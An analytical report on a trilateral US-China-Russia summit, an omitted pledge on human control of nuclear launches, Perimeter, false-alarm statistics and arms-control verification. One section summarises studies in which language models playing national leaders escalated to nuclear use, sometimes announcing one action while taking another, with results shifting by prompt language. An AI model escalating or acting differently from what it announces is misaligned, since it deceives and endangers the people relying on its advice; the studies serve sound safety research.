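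The day after the trilateral meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, but it only requires a person to be "involved", which is weaker than control. Bessent produced no text, and the article quotes no Chinese official. If his account is accurate, Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met without Putin and in substance renewed part of the Lima understanding. That would make American or Chinese reluctance a weaker explanation for the Declaration's silence than the results published on the day suggested.

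### Four systems and one sentence

#### A machine that launches by itself

Imagine a program that fires missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack. Nobody decides anything, so the pledge would clearly forbid it.

None of the three governments is known to have such a system. Perry World House says governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow but have not formally renounced it. With the pledge, the three governments would have done so, at least politically. This would matter in practice mostly in the future, if shorter warning times tempted a government to take people out of the process.

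#### A system that acts when contact with the leaders is lost

The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command. By his account, the leadership would activate the system in a crisis. Perimeter would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and got no answer, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

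Soviet planners reportedly considered a version of Perimeter without the duty officers and rejected it. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said Perimeter was still on duty. There is no reliable public information on how it works today or whether it uses modern AI.

If Yarynich's description still holds, Perimeter is compatible with the pledge, because human officers make the final decision. They are not the country's leaders, but the pledge does not specify who must be in control. A version without the officers would be harder to judge. Russia could argue that the leader who activated it had made the decision in advance. Another government could reply that nobody controls a launch that happens after the only person who authorised it is dead. The Lima wording does not settle this dispute. A stricter wording would require a person to decide after the attack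 has been detected.

Governments may also have a reason to be vague about human control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental research suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because they reduce human control. An enemy may doubt that a surviving officer would retaliate, but has less reason to doubt that an automated system would.

#### A program that recommends a strike

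A program could warn a leader that missiles are on their way and recommend launching within six minutes. If the leader agreed, the pledge would be kept because a person made the decision, even if the leader had no time to examine the recommendation.

Decision times can be even shorter. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds during its May 2025 conflict with India to judge whether an incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead, Su and colleagues report. The three powers in Shenzhen usually have more time because of the distances between them. But Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, has put its nuclear reaction time at "within a few minutes".

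The pledge would not require the leader to see the evidence, hear a second opinion or receive an option other than launching. Governments have been more precise in talks on autonomous conventional weapons. According to a UN summary that Su and colleagues cite, states consider it necessary for people to have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and to be able to interrupt or deactivate it. Similar conditions could make a nuclear pledge relevant to machine advice, but they would make the pledge harder to agree on. In the conventional weapons talks, Russia rejected discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" as inappropriate.

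#### A program that only sorts sensor data

A program could also only label a heat signal as a missile launch or as something harmless, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds. The pledge would barely restrict such a program, which recommends nothing and leaves every later decision to officers and leaders. But the label can start the whole process, and a leader who believes it may feel that there is only one decision left to make.

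### What an alarm is worth

A calculation shows how a very accurate warning system can still mislead. The numbers are illustrative, since governments keep the real ones secret. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at any given check is one in a million. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks made when there is no attack.

In 100 million checks, there would be 100 real attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would therefore be real, or about 1%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

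(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

Real attacks are so rare in this example that even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance that an alarm means a real attack |
|---|---|
| None | About 1% |
| The system detects every attack | About 1% |
| False alarms are 100 times rarer | About 50% |
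| A second, fully independent system with the same accuracy also gives an alarm | About 99% |
| The second system repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms | About 9% |
| The prior chance of attack is one in 1,000, as it might be in a crisis | About 91% |

Independent confirmation makes a very large difference here, but better detection makes almost none. Even a modest overlap in the errors of two sources, such as satellites and radars whose data pass through one program, removes most of the benefit of having the second source.

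An officer who knows that the system detects 99% of attacks could easily conclude that an alarm is 99% likely to be real. In the basic example, the actual probability is about 1%. If the officer approved every alarm and the leader launched each time, about 99 out of 100 launches would respond to an attack that had never happened, even with a human in the loop every time.

People can improve on the machine only if they have information it has not used. Stanislav Petrov had such information in 1983, when the Soviet warning system reported only five missiles. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few. This kind of judgement takes time and the authority to disagree with the system. It can also go wrong in a crisis, because the same alarm deserves much more belief if an attack has become more likely, and fear can make leaders overestimate that likelihood.

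Faster software could help if commanders used the minutes it saved to check the alarm rather than just to launch sooner. Perry World House similarly argues that AI affects the military less through what any single model can do and mainly through training, doctrine and routine. The pledge would not have covered any of those three.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they advise on a crisis or take a leader's place. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early experiment in which five models played out a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. Three studies from 2026 used newer models and quite different designs.

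Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

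All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen very aggressive actions, but not all-out war.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is relevant to a leader with minutes to decide, but Payne notes that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other features of those scenarios.

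*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, used separate multiple-choice questions instead of a continuous game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose to use them in less than 2%.

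The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias.

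Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether AI models' advice on nuclear use changes with the language used. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on its last move against an opponent that could not retaliate. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the task as a board game in which launching guaranteed victory. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Five other models recommended launching in most runs in every language.

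In a further test, Touchent explicitly told Claude to reason in English, and its launch rate in that scenario rose from 40% to 93%. When told to reason in Japanese, with the prompt still in English, Claude had a launch rate of 37%. Each figure rests on only 30 runs, and Touchent did not test Russian or Chinese, the languages that would matter most for the other two powers in Shenzhen.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games, in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, and in at least 93% of Touchent's runs. These figures are not directly comparable, because a game with many turns offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. But they show that one experiment can't establish a model's general tendency to use nuclear weapons, because the results depend too much on the rules, the goal and the available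 options.

The studies are even weaker evidence about existing command systems. None of them tested warning software, and there is no public evidence that any of the three governments relies on a general-purpose chatbot for advice on nuclear launches. A military system would have its own instructions, data and safeguards. None of the studies gave the same scenarios to human leaders or officers for comparison, and newer models have replaced many of those tested.

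The experiments show that a confident recommendation can depend on details that should not matter, such as the language of reasoning or which of several identical runs the user sees. A leader who receives one answer in a crisis could not know this. The pledge would not have required any testing, though a military that wanted to use such a system would need to test all of it repeatedly beforehand, including under deadlines.

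### Whether the pledge would have been worth having

The main argument for the pledge is that it would have turned separate national statements into a shared norm. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including all three in Shenzhen, as having already made such a statement. A joint pledge would have let each of the three hold the others to the same words. It might also have put some pressure on Israel and North Korea, the two that have not made a statement.

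The pledge would also have required few concessions. Diplomats could have used it as a starting point for later talks about whether "human control" covers Perimeter, or how much time and information a leader needs to exercise it.

Critics can object that the pledge would be too easy to sign. A government could sign it while secretly automating its forces, so a signature would reveal little about its plans. The public might also believe that the leaders had dealt with AI in nuclear command when they had only ruled out its least likely use. Daryl Kimball made a similar complaint about the Declaration's sentence on nuclear war, telling Renshaw and Hunnicutt, "We need much more than rhetoric."

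Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Moscow institute IMEMO, opposed raising the subject at the summit at all. When Lenta.ru asked him about the South China Morning Post report three days before the meeting, he replied that AI in weapons of mass destruction was getting too much attention and that working-level discussions at the UN were enough. He said that nobody was ready for serious transparency in this field and that, with technology developing so quickly, well-meaning slogans did more to raise questions than to ease tension. He also found the newspaper's report unconvincing because China had never shown any interest in nuclear transparency.

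The point about transparency is strong, because without transparency the three governments could not show one another that they were keeping even a simple promise. Nothing in the Declaration suggests that China had changed its mind. The argument about the UN is weaker, since Russia's own position there was that the nuclear-armed states should talk among themselves first. Stefanovich does not speak for the Russian government, but if his view and the government's both prevailed, there would be hardly anywhere left to negotiate.

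Perry World House counters the concern about the speed of technology by arguing that armed forces adopt new systems slowly, so an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that remain in flux for years, not months. The pace of change matters even less for a ban on machine launch, since states can require a person to make the launch decision, whatever software is in use. Stefanovich's objection is stronger against detailed rules on advice or warning, which might need frequent revision.

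A pledge could also displace harder measures if leaders used it as proof that they had done enough. Shenzhen is not an example of this, because the leaders left out the AI pledge and still did not agree on launch notification, transparency or cuts. On balance, the pledge would have slightly improved the Declaration, mainly by ruling out launch by machine in a text that all three leaders accepted.

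### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Arms-control inspectors check things they can see and count. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and under New START inspectors could visit bases and compare what they found with official data. Building a new missile force takes years and is hard to hide completely.

Software leaves far fewer traces. The same computer can run a program that waits for human approval or one that does not, and its operators could switch programs after the inspectors leave. Showing the code to a rival might reveal weaknesses that the rival could use in a cyberattack. If the program uses machine learning, even full access might not reveal how it will respond to every signal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions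 that lead to catastrophic escalation.

Human control also depends on how people behave. An inspector could confirm that a launch requires two officers to turn keys, but could not confirm whether those officers would ever question a machine's warning.

Some researchers think these problems are manageable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Baker's proposal to focus on what inspectors can verify, such as the advanced chips that AI systems need. It also cites Hickey, who draws on the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles to argue that permitted AI systems should be made technically distinguishable from restricted ones.

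Counting chips could help limit very large AI systems, but it would do little to enforce human control over nuclear weapons. A simple program can order a launch, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter long before modern AI chips existed. Hickey's idea is more promising. For example, governments could physically separate warning computers from launch controls, so that an order could pass between them only if a person acted. Inspectors could in principle check this gap without reading the software, though they would need access to some of each country's most secret facilities.

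Other proposals are meant to give partial assurance. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on which AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they reduce the risks, with independent audits. Reports could be misleading, and no government is likely to let foreigners audit its command system soon. Even so, the other countries would learn more from a published list of the functions in which a country does and does not use AI than from a general promise of human control.

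SIPRI (2025) notes that no dedicated framework governs AI in nuclear systems and that existing initiatives have focused mainly on human control. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems they find destabilising, and agree on principles for accountability, safety and reliability testing. They also see a chance for agreement on launch-on-warning postures, under which a country would fire before the attacking warheads land. The three governments could, for instance, promise never to launch in response to a warning that only an AI system had assessed. That promise would be as hard to verify as the Lima sentence, but it would apply to sensor software, which the Lima sentence barely covers.

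## The promised dialogue and the reaction to it

As of 6 December 2026, seventeen days after the Declaration, there was no public sign that the promised dialogue had begun. No date, venue, delegation or agenda was publicly known, and nothing indicated whether ministers or specialists would take part. Reporters could have overlooked an American official's mention of the subject at a routine briefing, but they are very unlikely to have missed a first meeting of the three countries' nuclear negotiators.

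### What officials have said since

The fullest official comments come from Moscow. On 20 November Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister who handles arms control, said the leaders' meeting could become "a certain starting point". But he saw no grounds for saying that negotiations would begin soon, let alone for discussing their format. According to RIA Novosti, he said the same of any "formalised dialogue in this sphere", whether with the United States alone or among all three countries.

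Ryabkov's answer sounds like a retreat from point 4, which Putin had accepted a day earlier. It may not be one, because he was asked about nuclear arms control, which usually means limits on weapons, while point 4 promises talks on reducing risks. Russia could refuse to negotiate limits and still discuss hotlines or missile tests. But Ryabkov did not draw that distinction, and if Russia were about to open talks on reducing risks, he would probably have said so.

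Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign-policy aide, was slightly more encouraging on 25 November. He said the foreign ministries would "naturally" keep working on what the leaders had discussed, Life.ru reported. No three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned, but the ministries could arrange further contacts themselves. The officials now responsible for the promise have no known deadline or instructions.

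Russia also has reasons not to hurry. Two days before the summit, Dmitry Peskov said that arms control was a matter for Russia and the United States to discuss, according to a RIA Novosti headline. According to NTI, Moscow has made a change in American support for Ukraine a condition for further progress on nuclear risks. If that condition still holds, the dialogue could be delayed until the war is settled.

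The leaders could next meet at the Group of 20 summit, which Trump is due to host at a golf resort in Florida in December. Renshaw and Hunnicutt expected Trump to meet Xi there. Putin said he would consider going, after discussing it with Trump, but would have to take the situation in Russia into account. The three could name their chief negotiators there, which would not require any agreement about nuclear weapons. If Putin stays away, Trump and Xi could still discuss the questions that concern only their two countries.

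### Whether AI could enter the talks

Point 4 does not mention or exclude AI, and no official from the three governments is known to have said publicly whether the talks will cover it.

Ryabkov came closest to raising AI, though he did not name it. Kommersant reported him as saying that it would be "imprudent" to reduce security and stability to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons are appearing. Russian officials who make this argument usually mean missile defence, long-range conventional missiles or weapons in space. An agenda that broad could include software in warning systems, but it would also give the three governments more to argue about before they could hold a first meeting.

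A Russian diplomat could also cite statements by Ushakov and Putin to put AI on the agenda. Ushakov said that diplomats would continue "in the context of" the Shenzhen discussions, and Putin said those discussions included AI. But Putin described a conversation about AI in general, so the talks would not necessarily cover nuclear command.

NTI's proposals before the summit show what the talks might cover. Besides a commitment to human control, NTI wanted the three governments to agree on senior-level channels for discussing AI and nuclear risk. It also proposed regular "fail-safe" reviews, in which each government would check its own nuclear weapons and related systems for dangers, including those that AI introduces.

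These reviews avoid much of the difficulty of inspecting software because no foreigner would need to see it. They might also find faults that a pledge on human control would not address, such as errors shared by two supposedly independent sensors. However, other governments could not tell a thorough review from a superficial one, although a government has its own reasons to want a warning system that works.

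### Other channels

#### The five-power process

China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States already have a formal dialogue on nuclear matters, the P5 process, which they take turns chairing. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that the process has produced no tangible results on arms control or disarmament since it began in 2010.

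The P5 process, which brings together the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, has produced a shared glossary of nuclear terms, which suggests a modest use for it. Governments have no common definition of human control, and the five could try to write one. They would have to decide whether the term covers only the decision to launch or also the warnings and advice that lead to it. A definition would not commit any of them to a policy, so Russia might find it easier to accept than a formal limit.

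The format also fits Russia's argument at the UN that the nuclear-armed states should discuss AI among themselves first, although it leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Britain and France already share the broad American position on human control. But if they join, five governments will have to approve a text instead of three, and Moscow may be reluctant to sit opposite three NATO members.

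#### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held a first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi affirmed human control in Lima. Trump and Xi have also raised AI in their meetings and, according to Scott Bessent, discussed its military use in Shenzhen. None of this amounts to a standing channel on AI in nuclear command, and NTI wrote on the eve of the summit that few channels existed for risks that cut across nuclear, cyber, space and AI.

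A bilateral channel could start from the Lima sentence and would bring together the two countries with the leading AI companies. But it would leave out Russia, which has the largest nuclear stockpile and, with Perimeter, the best-known automated retaliation system. The officials who handle AI may also know little about nuclear command. They are more likely to spend their time on chips, especially after reports that Nvidia chips were reaching China through Southeast Asia, which Renshaw and Hunnicutt describe as a source of growing tension.

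NTI also recommends better crisis communications between American and Chinese political and military leaders. A hotline would let a commander ask about a suspicious signal before acting on it. It would work whether a person or a program raised the alarm, if someone in the other capital answered in time and the commander believed the answer.

#### Launch notification

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. The messages go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to set up. Russia and China signed their own launch notification agreement in 2009.

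The United States and China are the only two of the three countries without such an agreement between them. NTI therefore proposes that they begin talks on a reciprocal agreement to complement the existing ones. The three countries would not need a new joint text, and Russia would not have to do anything.

Such an agreement would reduce one risk of machine-assisted warning, even without mentioning AI, because warning crews could rule out announced tests. But the notices would have to reach those crews and any software that now sorts the signals. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin.

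Launch notification would remove one regular source of doubt. It would not have prevented the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when no missile had been launched, and it would not help if a government announced a test to disguise an attack. China would give up little secrecy, since a government that fires a missile into the open ocean normally has to warn ships and aircraft to keep away. Of the measures that could follow from Shenzhen, this one offers the most benefit for the diplomatic effort required.

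### Critics and allies

Kimball calls the nuclear part of the Declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". The three governments had already endorsed the sentence on nuclear war in 2022, in a statement that went further on disarmament. He argues that a dialogue on nuclear risks is not new either, because the five-power process already exists.

That last criticism is fair, but it does not prove that the new talks will fail. A smaller group could move faster, particularly on matters such as launch notification that do not concern Britain or France. But the disputes over Ukraine, Taiwan and the size of arsenals are mostly among the three remaining countries.

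Kimball wants all five powers to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to the long-range missiles and bombers they already have. He also wants the United States and Russia to return to sustained talks on a successor to New START. China would probably resist the freeze because it would preserve the large American lead. The promise on warheads might be easier for Beijing to accept, since it would mostly restrict the United States and Russia, whose missiles can carry more warheads than they do now.

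Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, was more interested in the point about international courts than in the nuclear one. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he told Renshaw and Hunnicutt. He thought Putin "gained credibility and escape from pariah status", while Trump got a photo opportunity he did not need.

The analysts in CNA's *What historic Xi-Trump-Putin trilateral summit signals for global diplomacy* (2026) were more positive and saw political gains for all three leaders. The gains are clearest for Putin, who faces an international arrest warrant and governs an economy barely a tenth the size of China's. Xi hosted the meeting and used it to present China, Russia and the United States as the main victors of the Second World War. Trump's gain is harder to identify, because the text omits the nuclear cuts he had asked for, and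 Renshaw and Hunnicutt concluded that the Asian trip had produced few tangible victories.

The trip, they reported, raised new questions among American allies about Trump's closeness to Putin. Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner were expected in Berlin a few hours after the Shenzhen talks to meet Ukrainian officials and the European leaders who back Kyiv most closely. Andriy Sybiha, Ukraine's foreign minister, wrote on X that the summit had not been the "Yalta of Putin's dreams". The remark was aimed at Putin, but it also suggests some relief that the three leaders had not tried to settle the war without Ukraine. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who has been in a dispute with Beijing over Taiwan since 2025, appeared isolated at the APEC summit.

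These reactions were about Putin, Ukraine and Taiwan, not the nuclear dialogue. The allies still have a stake in the dialogue, because many of them rely on American nuclear weapons for protection and will want to know what Washington tells Beijing and Moscow about those forces. Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons but are not part of the promised talks.

The missing AI item drew much less attention. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a news report by Xiaodon Liang, criticises the Declaration for setting out no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. Dmitry Stefanovich, one of the few specialists to address the item directly, had said beforehand that it did not belong at the summit.

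### How much China accepted

The best defence of the meeting is that the three leaders had never held one like it and most of the older talks had stopped, so even an undated promise to talk is some progress. Washington ended its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States and China last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. According to The Straits Times, Putin called the Shenzhen meeting "highly productive" and said that its openness had helped the sides "better understand one another".

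Chinese statements from October show that the promise changed China's position less than it seems. The promise appears to reverse a long Chinese refusal. As late as 21 October, by Peskov's account in RT, China was not yet ready for three-way talks on nuclear arms. Four weeks later, Xi accepted a three-way nuclear dialogue in a joint text.

| Date | Chinese speaker | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
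| 15 October | Embassy in Washington | Arms control consultations with the United States | Possible, if Washington creates the conditions |
| 16 October | Mao Ning, Foreign Ministry | China joining disarmament negotiations | Unfair and unreasonable at this stage |
| 16 October | Li Chijiang, disarmament ambassador | Size of arsenals | The state with the largest arsenal must make drastic cuts |
| 19 November | Xi, in the Declaration | Three-way dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation | Accepted |

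Mao was responding to Trump's claim that the United States was already consulting China and Russia on denuclearisation. Ifeng's *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应* (2026) quotes the spokeswoman's answer, which rejected disarmament negotiations on the grounds that China's forces were far smaller than the other two countries'. The Declaration does not commit China to such negotiations. Beijing was not refusing all talks about nuclear weapons, since the embassy had not ruled out talks with Washington, and China had been discussing the subject with both Washington and Moscow in the five-power process for sixteen years. Xi's new step was to accept a dialogue with those two governments alone, on subjects that do not include the size of China's arsenal.

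Liang sees another possible change in the remarks that Xinhua released before the meeting. Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. Chinese leaders choose such texts carefully, so the omission could be a signal, but it could also be a courtesy to the two visiting leaders.

Other evidence suggests that China was being courteous. Only a month earlier, in a speech that Xinhua reported, Li had called for "drastic and substantive reductions", apparently by the United States, although Russia's stockpile is larger. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when the Chinese are asked to stop building, they ask whether the United States will give up 2,000 weapons. Trump may have been simplifying, and did not say when the exchange took place. If the figure is roughly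 right, China still wants the United States to cut first but is not asking for equal numbers, since removing 2,000 warheads would leave the United States with about 1,700, nearly three times as many as China has.

The embassy's conditions may matter more than the Declaration's wording. According to Sputnik, they include respect for Beijing's key interests. Taiwan is the most important of these, and China declined to follow up the November 2023 meeting because of American arms transfers to the island. Political disputes do not always stop practical contacts, since American and Chinese officials have still met quietly this year, on the margins of international gatherings, to discuss the accusation that China has resumed nuclear testing. But Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States must "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in the relationship. A new American arms sale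 could therefore end the three-way dialogue before its first meeting.
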